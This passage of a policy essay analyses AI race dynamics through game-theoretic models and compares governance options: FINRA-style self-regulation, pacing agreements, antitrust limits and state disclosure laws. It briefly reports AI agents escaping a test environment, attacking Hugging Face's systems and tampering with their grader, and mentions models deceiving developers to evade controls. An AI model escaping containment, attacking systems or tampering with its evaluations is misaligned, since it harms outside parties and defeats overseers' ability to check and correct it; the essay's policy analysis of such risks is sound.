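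Suppose only the advantage of cutting corners against a careful rival changes. A court decides that the careful company's methods show what the other company could have done, and orders the company that cut corners to pay $5 billion. Cutting corners against a careful rival now earns $5 billion instead of $10 billion, so a company that expects its rival to be careful will be careful too.

A's choice now depends on whether it trusts B to be careful, because A would still do better by cutting corners if B did. Let *p* be the probability, in A's view, that B will be careful. In billions of dollars, A expects 8*p* from being careful and 5*p* + 4(1 − *p*) from cutting corners, so it should be careful if *p* is above 4/7, or about 57%. At 70%, being careful is worth $5.6 billion and cutting corners $4.7 billion. Before the court's decision, cutting corners would have been worth $8.2 billion at the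 same probability. Lower exposure could remove the need for trust. If government contracts guaranteed a careful company $5 billion even when its rival cut corners, A would do better by being careful whatever B did.

The example makes cooperation look easier to define than it is. Askell and colleagues note that companies can cooperate to different degrees, and that some may defect unintentionally because they don't foresee the results of spending too little on safety. Even with an agreement, a company may be unable to tell whether its rival has broken it. Askell and colleagues also assume that companies care only about profit, though they consider this an implausible worst case. They warn that the assumption can be self-fulfilling, since a company that believes its rivals are purely selfish has less reason to trust them.

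### How much of the race comes from the prize

Researchers have since built models of companies acting over time, which help show which parts of the argument matter most. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game by Domingos and Han in which two companies choose between safe and unsafe development in each round. Unsafe work pays more and brings faster progress, and the company that has made the most progress by the end wins a prize of 100. But a winner that has worked unsafely may lose the prize and all its other earnings. The loser keeps its earnings.

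*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) calculates the equilibria of such a race when each company must choose one policy for the whole race. If an always-unsafe winner has less than about a 52% chance of losing everything, the only equilibrium is for both companies to be unsafe. Above about 92%, the only equilibrium is for both to be safe. Between these figures, either outcome is an equilibrium. At 90%, for example, a company facing an unsafe rival expects a payoff of about 6.8 if it is also unsafe and 5.4 if it is safe. In this game, the company that takes the risk bears all of it, so harm to outsiders cannot be what causes the race.

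Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure the separate causes. His model has three companies and covers the period between an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. When the companies race, the period lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their combined payoff would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to about 4%. This rule does not count losses to people outside the companies, so a public authority might prefer to go even slower.

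Two forces explain the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule in the model. A company that speeds up gets all the benefit of a better chance at the prize, but it bears only part of the danger that its speed creates for the three companies together. When Gan removes the contest for the prize first, more than 90% of the gap closes if racing carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, and 69% closes if it carries a 25% chance. The result depends on which force is removed first, and averaging over both orders lowers the contest's share to 65% and 44%, respectively. The contest to be first therefore explains roughly half of the problem or more, so evidence on whether leads in AI markets last matters a great deal to this debate.

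Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that racing companies would devote half their computing power to research. His results show what follows if companies race this fast, but they are not evidence that companies will. If the period is shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest makes the companies in his model devote that much computing power to research.

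The model is more useful for comparing remedies. If one company adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow down only partly, and the risk falls much less than it would under a rule for all three. Gan also applies the model to the White House accord, whose audits might lead companies to do more safety work but would leave each with as much to gain from speeding up as before. Even if every company had to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to about 54%.

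Gan finds one unexpected way to end the race, which is for all companies to publish their discoveries immediately. None could then get ahead, and each would bear the full danger of its own research because that research would advance everyone. They would therefore slow to the pace set by the common rule. Real open releases come later, leave out some of the research, and also help foreign rivals, so the result is weak evidence about today's open-weight models.

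### Whether the race needs a single prize

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, only one team can win, and the losers value a rival's success less as enmity rises. Gan's companies also compete for a commercial prize. In the actual market, several AI companies earn money at the same time, and a company that is a few months behind can still sell its models. Critics can reasonably object that assuming a single prize builds in much of the conclusion.

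Competitors may accept more risk when winning is worth much more than losing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds a "suicide region" in which companies rush to deploy AI even though they expect to lose on average, because waiting would hand nearly everything to a rival. An agreement to share enough of the winnings would remove this region. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which is about countries, gives the winner a payoff of 1 and a loser that avoids ruin 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If *W* is 0.1, the loser still gets 0.9, so a country whose rival has paused would be foolish to accept more than a 10% chance of ruin to win. If *W* is close to 1, it might accept almost any risk.

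However, companies may still race for a smaller prize. Askell and colleagues expect that AI development may have no finish line, and argue that companies would still hurry to stay ahead if leading brought a moderate advantage. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model this kind of competition between two companies in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Each company earns a continuing profit that rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's, and neither ever wins a final prize. Under some conditions, both still race for as long as they survive. So the argument can hold without a winner-take-all prize, provided that companies benefit from being ahead.

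### Whether repeated dealings can sustain restraint

Companies that expect to compete repeatedly can enforce restraint by going slowly as long as their rivals do and threatening to race if a rival speeds up. Askell and colleagues accept that repeated collective action problems are generally easier to solve than one-off ones, and that their simple payoff table probably makes cooperation look harder than it is.

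*Cooperating against Catastrophe* sets out when such a threat works. Each company can develop at any speed from 0 to 1, and can change speed at any time. Meanwhile, the level of capability that society can handle safely rises at a steady speed *g*. If the more advanced company goes beyond this level, both face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Let *α* be the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profit, and *β* the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. Fudenberg and Koh sum up the danger of racing in one number, the effective hazard, and compare it with two cutoffs:

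- Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the companies cannot sustain a safe pace together.
- Between this cutoff and (1 − *g*)*α*, either racing or a safe pace can sustain itself.
- Above (1 − *g*)*α*, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium, but keeping to a safe pace is.

With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case between them, with a hazard of 0.9. Both companies would be better off if both kept to the safe pace, but a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing is about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced. Each company's choice therefore depends on what it expects the other to do, much as in the payoff table after the court's decision. Faster progress on safety and more patient companies both make restraint easier to sustain.

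This is a serious answer to the claim that competition always defeats restraint, but it depends on conditions that AI companies may not meet. The hazard in the model includes only the companies' own lost profits. An AI system that helps criminals defraud millions of people might barely threaten those profits, in which case the companies would keep racing. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that both companies know where the safe level is. If they don't, a company could exceed it and plausibly deny having done so.

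Cooperation also requires each company to be able to see what the other is doing. In an extension of the model, a company's progress stays hidden until it releases a product. If the safe level rises at half of full speed, a company that races secretly for six months gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival can respond. A long enough delay in detection can make cooperation impossible when the hazard is between the two cutoffs. Real companies have unreleased models, and Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could reveal progress on them earlier.

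Armstrong and colleagues found in *Racing to the Precipice* that information about rivals usually makes a race more dangerous, which seems to contradict this advice. But each team in their model chooses only once, so learning that a rival is close can only make it take more risk. In the model where companies can keep adjusting their speed, the same information lets them detect cheating and respond to it.

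*Racing to Ruin* models a race in which a company that stops can never restart. If both companies are known to be rational and each sees at once when the other stops, they always stop by a definite point. But if they learn of a stop too slowly, both may keep going until disaster is certain. They do so in every equilibrium if each thinks it likely enough that its rival will never stop. At moderate levels of trust, faster detection can do harm at first, because each company would rather wait for proof that its rival has stopped than stop first. Repeated dealings are therefore most promising when the companies themselves are in danger, can observe one another and already have some trust. Outside institutions could help with observation and trust, but not with harms that leave the companies' profits intact.

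### The case from inside a boardroom

Formal models treat a company as a single decision-maker, but in practice directors may want to restrain a company that investors and staff want to speed up. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley were on the OpenAI board that dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, and both left it after his return. In *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board*, an article for The Economist, Toner and McCauley (2024) recall joining the board with cautious optimism, thinking that OpenAI's unusual structure might become a blueprint for responsible AI development. Their experience led them to conclude that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" and that governments need to regulate AI to tame market forces.

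Their testimony carries some weight because OpenAI had designed its board to withstand investor pressure, but it comes from two people who lost a dispute at one company. It also does not prove that competition was to blame, since investors can press a company for profit even when it has no close rival. It mainly supports the fifth premise, that people who stand to gain from continuing have too much influence over the decision.

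### Who has the right to accept the risk

In early September 2026, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, called for independent checks and agreed limits on advanced AI (Katanich, 2026, *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose ‘existential risk to humanity’*). On 14 September he sent an open letter to governments and AI companies. Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026) reports that he called voluntary self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient" to address existing harms or prevent autonomous models from getting around human safeguards. In a passage quoted in Arab News' *UN calls for ‘urgent action’ to rein in AI*, he objected that humanity relies almost entirely on "a small number of powerful companies" to make the right choices.

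Türk welcomed industry self-regulation and Amodei's proposal, published two days earlier, to pace the development of frontier AI. But he wanted the countries that host these companies to go further by verifying what models can do and by requiring companies to report serious incidents and check their effects on human rights. He also saw that governments can compete with one another by relaxing their rules to attract or protect their own AI companies, so he urged China and the United States to align their approaches.

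Türk's main objection would hold even if the economic argument failed. He wrote that no company should decide by itself "which risks the world must accept". If caution were profitable and being first brought no lasting reward, companies might behave very carefully, but their executives would still be choosing how much danger other people should live with, and those people would have no say.

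## The case for industry self-regulation under public supervision

Türk objected to companies deciding alone how much risk the public should bear. Under supervised self-regulation, companies would still write many of the rules, but a government agency could reject or change them, and every company would have to follow them. Supporters hope to keep the companies' expertise while removing the advantage a company gains by cutting corners. Most proposals for AI copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that regulates American stockbrokers.

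### How FINRA works

Since 1934 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has left much of the daily work of overseeing US financial markets to private bodies that it supervises. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, describes one of these bodies, FINRA, which every firm that trades securities for customers has to join. It has more than 3,000 members. Because there is no alternative body, a firm that dislikes a rule can't switch to a more lenient regulator. Industry fees fund FINRA's budget of $1.3 billion, which is almost as large as the SEC's.

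FINRA writes detailed rules on matters such as fraud, record-keeping and how firms supervise their staff. A minor change takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, but the SEC has 60 days to reverse it. A major revision needs public comment and SEC approval first, which often takes a few months. Both routes are much faster than passing a law. The SEC also sets rules for FINRA's board and currently requires a majority of directors to be independent of the industry.

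FINRA's examiners inspect members and investigate suspected violations. FINRA can fine a firm, make it repay customers, suspend it or ban it from the business permanently. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to the federal courts. The SEC's role is partly required by the Constitution, because Congress cannot give government power to an unsupervised private body. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA could not expel a brokerage, Alpine Securities, before the SEC could review the decision. A self-regulatory body for AI that wanted to shut down a developer quickly might therefore need a government agency that could review its orders just as quickly.

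### Scandals and reforms

FINRA and its predecessor have missed serious misconduct. In 1994 economists noticed that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market, who quoted prices in eighths of a dollar, almost never used the odd eighths for many popular stocks. The smallest gap between their buying and selling prices was therefore 25 cents a share instead of 12.5. An investor who bought and then sold 1,000 shares lost at least $250 to the dealers, when the loss could have been $125. The dealers' own association, which later became part of FINRA, was responsible for policing them. The SEC responded by requiring more varied boards, with seats for the public.

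Bernie Madoff ran an enormous fraud for years from a brokerage that belonged to the same system, and FINRA created an office for whistleblowers only after the fraud collapsed. The SEC also missed the fraud despite repeated tips. A public supervisor provides a second chance to catch misconduct, but it can fail for the same reasons as the private body it supervises.

Critics also complain that FINRA reveals too little about its work and that it has a conflict of interest because it spends the fines it collects. People under investigation lack some of the protections they would have against a government prosecutor. Thomas, who wants to copy the model, thinks the law creating a new body could fix these faults. The SEC has compared the model with other designs and consistently found that its expertise, flexibility and lower cost outweigh the danger of capture. But the SEC helps run the system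 it was judging, and nobody can observe how much fraud a different system would have prevented.

### A FINRA for AI, created by law

Thomas proposes that Congress create a new supervising agency and require every company above certain thresholds for computing power, revenue and research spending to join a self-regulatory body. The agency would designate the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that most leading developers have already joined, as that body. The Forum would charge fees so it could pay market salaries, and could borrow safety staff from its members to help write technical rules. It could update a test immediately, but the agency could suspend the change.

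Suppose a new model scores above the limit on a test of biological knowledge. Its developer would have to run further tests and submit the results before release. If the results were poor, it would have to improve the safeguards or hold the model back. If it released the model anyway, the body could suspend it and impose a fine, and the agency might be able to sue if the body did nothing.

Compulsory membership could stop a race. In the earlier example of two companies, A earned $2 billion more by cutting corners if B was careful, and $4 billion more if B was not. An expected fine of more than $4 billion would make it more profitable for A to be careful in both cases. If the body caught only half of all violations, the fine would have to exceed $8 billion, so suspending the model might be a more practical threat. But if membership were voluntary, A could leave the body, cut corners and keep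 the profit.

An AI body would have perhaps a dozen members, each with great political influence. Thomas thinks so few members would be easier to watch than thousands of brokers, among whom a fraudster like Madoff could hide. However, FINRA can ban one small brokerage without much disruption, whereas suspending a leading AI model could interrupt the work of millions of people. Thomas would also give each member a seat on the board, so with 12 members an independent majority would require at least 13 outside directors, all able to follow technical arguments between rivals.

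### Hassabis's framework

The idea gained a powerful supporter in July 2026, when Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, used *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* to propose a US standards body modelled on FINRA. He stepped down from running Google's AI efforts in August and is now DeepMind's chair, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

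The body would first decide which models count as frontier models, using benchmarks that it would update as AI improved. Developers would voluntarily submit these models for review up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and national laboratories to test for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattacks and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before release in the United States. This requirement would also apply to foreign and open-weight models, but start-ups and universities with weaker models would be exempt.

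Hassabis expects the body to consult companies about its first tests and later to write its own secret ones. A company that knows the questions in advance can train its model to answer them without making it safer in general. If the danger became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers. In his essay, Hassabis does not specify what would trigger a slowdown or who would have to approve it.

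The essay calls for a board that includes independent experts and open-source representatives. Hassabis went further in an interview with Axios (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026), describing a board with an independent majority. He hoped the body would be working before the end of the year. TechCentral reported that the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the plan within a day. Amodei preferred a federal agency with its own legal power to block models.

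Companies had a practical reason to want a settled procedure. In June the US government had used export controls to force two of Anthropic's models off the market days after their launch, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their return without established rules. Under Hassabis's plan, a developer would know the tests beforehand and have an agreed way to fix faults found after release. But TechCentral notes that the government would keep its export-control powers and could still act outside the process. The plan also leaves unclear how an American body would make Chinese developers submit their models.

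*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a Council on Foreign Relations paper by three former officials and technology-policy specialists, compares the plan's industry funding to the way banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate the banks' own products before the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA's outside directors are meant to prevent such conflicts of interest, but they may acquire their own over time. The paper proposes dividing the funding so that companies pay for shared testing equipment and only non-industry money pays for defining "safe" and "tested".

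An AI self-regulatory body would also face problems that FINRA never has. It could discover a new method of attack that was itself a national security secret, and its early access to every leading model would make it a prime target for spies. Brokerage rules offer little help with testing models, since AI has no settled science of testing and a model can change after it passes. The body would also need guaranteed access to models, because each company currently decides what outsiders may examine, one release at a time.

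### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Hassabis's essay prompted Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to discuss a joint standards body, CNN reported in a story carried by Scripps News. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was meanwhile considering a similar regulator that would report to the SEC. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against the idea, but the three companies continued their talks with or without the administration. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI publicly confirmed the work on 15 September.

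By late September the companies had dropped government oversight from the plan. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays a report by the technology news site The Information that a draft White House order for a federally supervised body had failed to win enough support inside the administration. The companies intended to set up their own Standards Authority for Frontier AI by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They still described FINRA as the model, but the two bodies would share little beyond the industry's role in writing standards.

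| Feature | FINRA | Hassabis's framework | Standards Authority, as reported in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for brokerages | Voluntary at first, then a condition of releasing a frontier model in the US | Three companies plan it; no law makes others join |
| Funding | Industry fees | Mostly industry | Not reported |
| Board | Majority from outside the industry | Majority from outside the industry | Not reported |
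| Rules | FINRA writes them; the SEC can approve, reject or reverse them | The body writes tests and works with federal agencies | The body writes standards for testing, incident reports and auditors |
| Public supervisor | SEC | Federal government, in a form not yet specified | None |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension and permanent bans | Eventually, exclusion from the US market | Not set out |
| Appeals | FINRA, then the SEC and federal courts | Not specified | Not reported |

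The Standards Authority would therefore be industry self-regulation without public supervision. Shared incident-reporting rules would still let companies learn from each other's accidents, and certified auditors would be better than auditors each company chooses for itself. But a member could leave when a rule became expensive, and no public authority could correct a weak standard.

The body appears not to have started work by early December 2026. One news aggregator reported an October launch, but neither the companies nor a major news organisation seems to have confirmed it. The White House accord has moved faster. Officials met the signatories on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, and the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. They committed to minimum standards for their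 internal controls by 31 January 2027. These deadlines cover each company's own controls and do not create a common regulator.

The administration's attitude makes a federal supervisor less likely for now. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that on the day he signed the accord, Trump promised neither to limit AI development nor to support calls for guardrails. He also suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee the accord.

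### Private regulators that compete

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that the government set the results it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to hire one of these regulators, but could choose which. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better ways of checking AI systems, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that failed to deliver the required results.

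For example, the government might require that models answer no more than one in 10,000 requests for help with a serious crime. One private regulator might monitor its clients' models automatically for $20 million a year, and another might send in teams of specialists for $30 million. If both met the target, companies would tend to choose the cheaper one. If government tests found that the first regulator's clients were answering five requests in 10,000, that regulator would lose its licence and its clients would have to go elsewhere. Officials would need to know how to measure the result, but not how to design the best method of achieving it.

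Companies might prefer a lenient regulator, just as banks could favour an agency that gave generous credit ratings. The threat of losing its licence deters a regulator from leniency only if the government can detect the leniency in time. That seems possible for common harms, but much harder for disasters. If a lax regulator's clients would cause one serious accident every ten years on average, the chance of seeing none in the first three years is about 74%. The regulator would probably keep its licence and attract more clients in the meantime.

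The government could check the private regulators' methods instead of waiting for accidents, but this would bring back the problem of expertise. Thomas objects that officials would have to develop and run their own tests, repeating much of the work they were paying others to do. He would rather have one self-regulatory body do the audits or set procedures that outside auditors can verify more easily. A market of a dozen frontier developers could also support only a few specialist regulators, so the government might hesitate to close one.

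Other proposals would protect companies from lawsuits if they join a certified private body. In one version, a body could lose its certification over one member's safety failure, giving members a reason to watch each other. California's SB-813 bill would create a commission to license independent organisations that verify AI models. Thomas thinks the bill would not stop a race because companies could choose not to take part. Clark himself said at a meeting in October 2026 that safety testing should not be completely voluntary and that he favoured regulation by the countries that produce AI, as reported in The Business Times' *AI risks may exceed opportunities without safeguards and ethical framework*.

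### Pacing the frontier

A standards body that tests finished models may do little about how fast companies build new ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) went further than most earlier industry proposals by arguing for a slowdown, for two reasons. AI had been improving much faster since the summer, largely because companies were using AI to build its next generation, a process known as recursive self-improvement. He also thought that a recent accident at OpenAI could have been catastrophic with more capable models.

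In that accident, about 1,200 AI agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face's computer systems, and they tried to tamper with the software that was grading them. The economic damage was small. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar group of agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

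When campaigners called for a pause in 2023, he thought a pause made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers have something relevant to study. He believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk if companies spent it on safety research. Under pacing, companies would continue training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had.

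His plan has three steps, which need not happen in strict order:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access to its work. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying them.

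The second step would most directly reduce the pressure to race. Suppose each company builds a new generation of models every four months and uses it to help build the next. If they all agreed to spend two more months on safety checks before using each new model this way, they would build two generations a year instead of three. A company that did this alone would fall behind. The evaluators from the first step could reveal whether a company had secretly skipped the checks.

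Holland & Knight reports that Altman and Elon Musk, who leads xAI's parent company SpaceX, joined Amodei's call the same day. Publicly supporting a slower pace is far from agreeing on what each company would delay and for how long. US House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN shortly afterwards that the companies had no consensus on standards, according to Scripps News.

### Why a slowdown could be illegal

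American competition law makes the second step risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or limiting output, as illegal per se, which means the companies cannot defend them by pointing to their benefits. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Holland & Knight warns that lawyers for a customer could describe pacing as an agreement to limit output or slow innovation.

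Good intentions may not protect an industry's self-imposed rules from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding by its members. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court answered that antitrust law assumes competition is beneficial and that only Congress could make an exception.

Subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini have made a similar argument in a lawsuit against the four companies behind those products. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, they claim that the companies agreed to slow down after Amodei published his essay, and that the slowdown would make paid subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs will need to show a real agreement, since companies can make similar public statements without one. Successful antitrust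 plaintiffs can usually recover three times their losses. If 20 million subscribers had each lost $20, for example, the companies would owe $1.2 billion.

Legal uncertainty can discourage companies from cooperating even when no court would object. According to Just Security, in-house lawyers at AI companies are reluctant to let researchers contact their counterparts elsewhere about security problems. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act treats joint research and standard-setting more leniently, but Holland & Knight considers its protection only partial. The Act suits a shared safety test better than an agreement that limits each company's own research.

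The government could make more room for cooperation without a new law. An essay in Lawfare suggests that the Justice Department and the FTC announce that they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. The two agencies have been reviewing their guidance on collaboration between competitors, and the International Center for Law & Economics recommended that they protect collaborations whose members together hold no more than 20% of a market, or 25% for research. Such limits would help smaller developers, but the leading AI companies' combined market share is probably far too large to qualify. Another essay in Lawfare says the antitrust problem is most acute for a coordinated pause, because companies would be agreeing to stop work on their most profitable products.

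### Whether pacing would create a cartel

CBS News reports that Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver" covering certain conversations about safety. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a larger request, in which AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. "Moat-digging" is the Trump administration's term for companies protecting their position from new competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a "ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

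*Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, objects that Anthropic and other large companies could afford expensive rules that would crush newcomers. It adds that open-source models may be the greatest long-term threat to companies that sell closed ones. A slowdown could therefore protect the leaders' profits while appearing to protect the public. Customers would wait longer for better models, and the companies could spend less on competing with one another.

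Thomas replies that a frontier model already costs billions of dollars to develop, so the cost of following safety rules would keep few competitors out. Hassabis's exemption for weaker models would also protect most start-ups. These replies are less convincing for developers just behind the frontier. The body that sets the threshold would decide when they come under the rules, and their established rivals would help fund that body.

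A slowdown limited to the leaders would help these followers. The best open-weight model was about three months behind the public frontier in December 2026, so a six-month delay could let its developer catch up. An agreement among a few companies is therefore an unattractive way to protect their profits. The risk of being caught also gives them a strong reason to ask for limits on everyone else, including open-weight developers, which is what their critics fear.

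Public supervision could answer the legal objection. Thomas argues that an AI body created by Congress could coordinate safety rules without breaking antitrust law, as FINRA does for brokers. But supervision does not always stop competitors from fixing prices. Members of the New York Stock Exchange charged customers fixed commissions until 1975, when the SEC ended the practice. The Supreme Court ruled that year that the fixed rates had been immune from antitrust law because Congress had given the SEC power over them. An AI supervisor would need to check that each delay served a specific safety purpose and reject agreements on prices or customers.

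Even if a voluntary pact is legal, a developer that wants to go faster can still refuse to join. For this reason Amodei himself, in a passage quoted by The American Conservative, considers regulation the most effective way to pace development.

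## The case for binding public regulation

Amodei's preference for regulation follows from the competition between AI developers. Suppose, with invented figures, that two months of outside testing would cost a developer $1 billion in sales, and that if it waited alone, it would lose another $3 billion as customers moved to rivals. If the law made every developer wait, testing would cost it $1 billion instead of $4 billion. No company would have to trust its rivals' promises, and newcomers that had signed no agreement would have the same duty as everyone else.

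Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, argued in October 2026 that the AI industry has "too much of a collective action problem" for voluntary promises to hold, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. Many people in the industry also want government involved. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI development, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides.

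A developer that secretly skipped the tests could still gain up to $4 billion, so detecting and penalizing violations matters as much as requiring the tests. Legislators have four main tools: mandatory disclosure, mandatory outside testing, approval before release, and liability backed by insurance.

### Compulsory disclosure

A disclosure law requires a developer to publish how it manages risk but lets the company decide whether to release a model. California enacted one, SB 53, in September 2025. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Its heaviest duties apply to "large" developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

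SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company sets capability thresholds, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased weights and manages the risks of models it uses internally. If the company materially changes the framework, it must publish and justify the new version within 30 days. With each new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state a confidential summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. The law prohibits retaliation against safety staff who report serious dangers.

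New York's RAISE Act now closely follows California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an earlier version in December 2025 but objected that it lacked "adequate specificity", and she signed amendments in March 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The final text uses the same thresholds as SB 53 but differs on reporting and enforcement (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*).

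| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after establishing it, or having good reason to believe it happened |
| Deadline if lives are in immediate danger | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
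| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by the developers |
| Who can change the requirements | The legislature, with yearly advice on the definitions | The new office can add reporting duties; the legislature can change the rest |

Both laws make voluntary promises legally binding, because the state can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework. But neither sets a minimum standard for safeguards, so a company can still loosen its rules if it publishes a justification. The fines are also small. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue earns $1 million in about ten minutes. Legislators originally planned larger fines. The California State Assembly recorded that SB 53's maximum was cut from $10 million, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*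 reports that New York's limits had been $10 million and $30 million.

The definition of a critical safety incident leaves another gap. Three of its four categories require death, injury or a catastrophe, defined as a single event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face caused little economic damage, so a developer's duty to report a similar accident could depend on how it interpreted the fourth category.

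Supporters regard disclosure as a first step. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later regulation without freezing the technology. Disclosure was also politically achievable. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that state bills moved from liability towards transparency after the controversy over SB 1047, a stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The laws that passed resemble what careful companies already did. Anthropic, for example, says much of its SB 53 compliance framework reflects practices it had followed for years. SB 53 should therefore change more at companies that used to disclose less.

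### Compulsory outside testing

By June 2026, Amodei thought disclosure was no longer enough. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had shown that frontier models pose serious cybersecurity risks, and he expected biological risks to follow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he called for mandatory third-party tests in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

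Anthropic (2026) published a legislative proposal with the essay. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, if they also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test would cover a company that has built a powerful model but still has few customers.

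Under this proposal, a developer would run its own tests and publish a risk report at least every six months. An evaluator with no financial interest in the developer would receive the unredacted report, access to the most capable models and answers to reasonable questions. The evaluator would publish a review saying whether it agreed with the developer's conclusions and found the redactions appropriate. The developer could protect trade secrets, but it could not generally stop the evaluator from publishing its concerns.

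The proposal is also meant to stop companies from seeking out lenient evaluators. A government agency could rate evaluators on their rigour and assign the best ones to developers at random, and a common industry fund could pay them. Evaluators would then have less reason to please a particular company than auditors do under the White House accord, which lets companies choose their own.

Somebody must be able to act on test results. OpenAI published its own plan eight days before Anthropic's, and its evaluators could not block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The institute adds that policymakers have not yet built most of what OpenAI's plan needs to work.

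### Approval before release

Amodei mainly compares AI to aviation. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new airliner's design before it can carry passengers, though it delegates some of the checking to manufacturers. Amodei argues that powerful AI models resemble airliners because they are valuable to the economy but could kill many people if badly designed. He wants the government to be able to block or reverse the release of any model that does not meet high safety standards.

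The comparison with aircraft certification is a better guide to who should approve AI systems than to how to assess them. Engineers can bend a wing until it breaks and compare the force required with the forces it will meet in flight. AI evaluators have no equivalent calculation, so approval of an AI system would provide less assurance than an aircraft certificate does.

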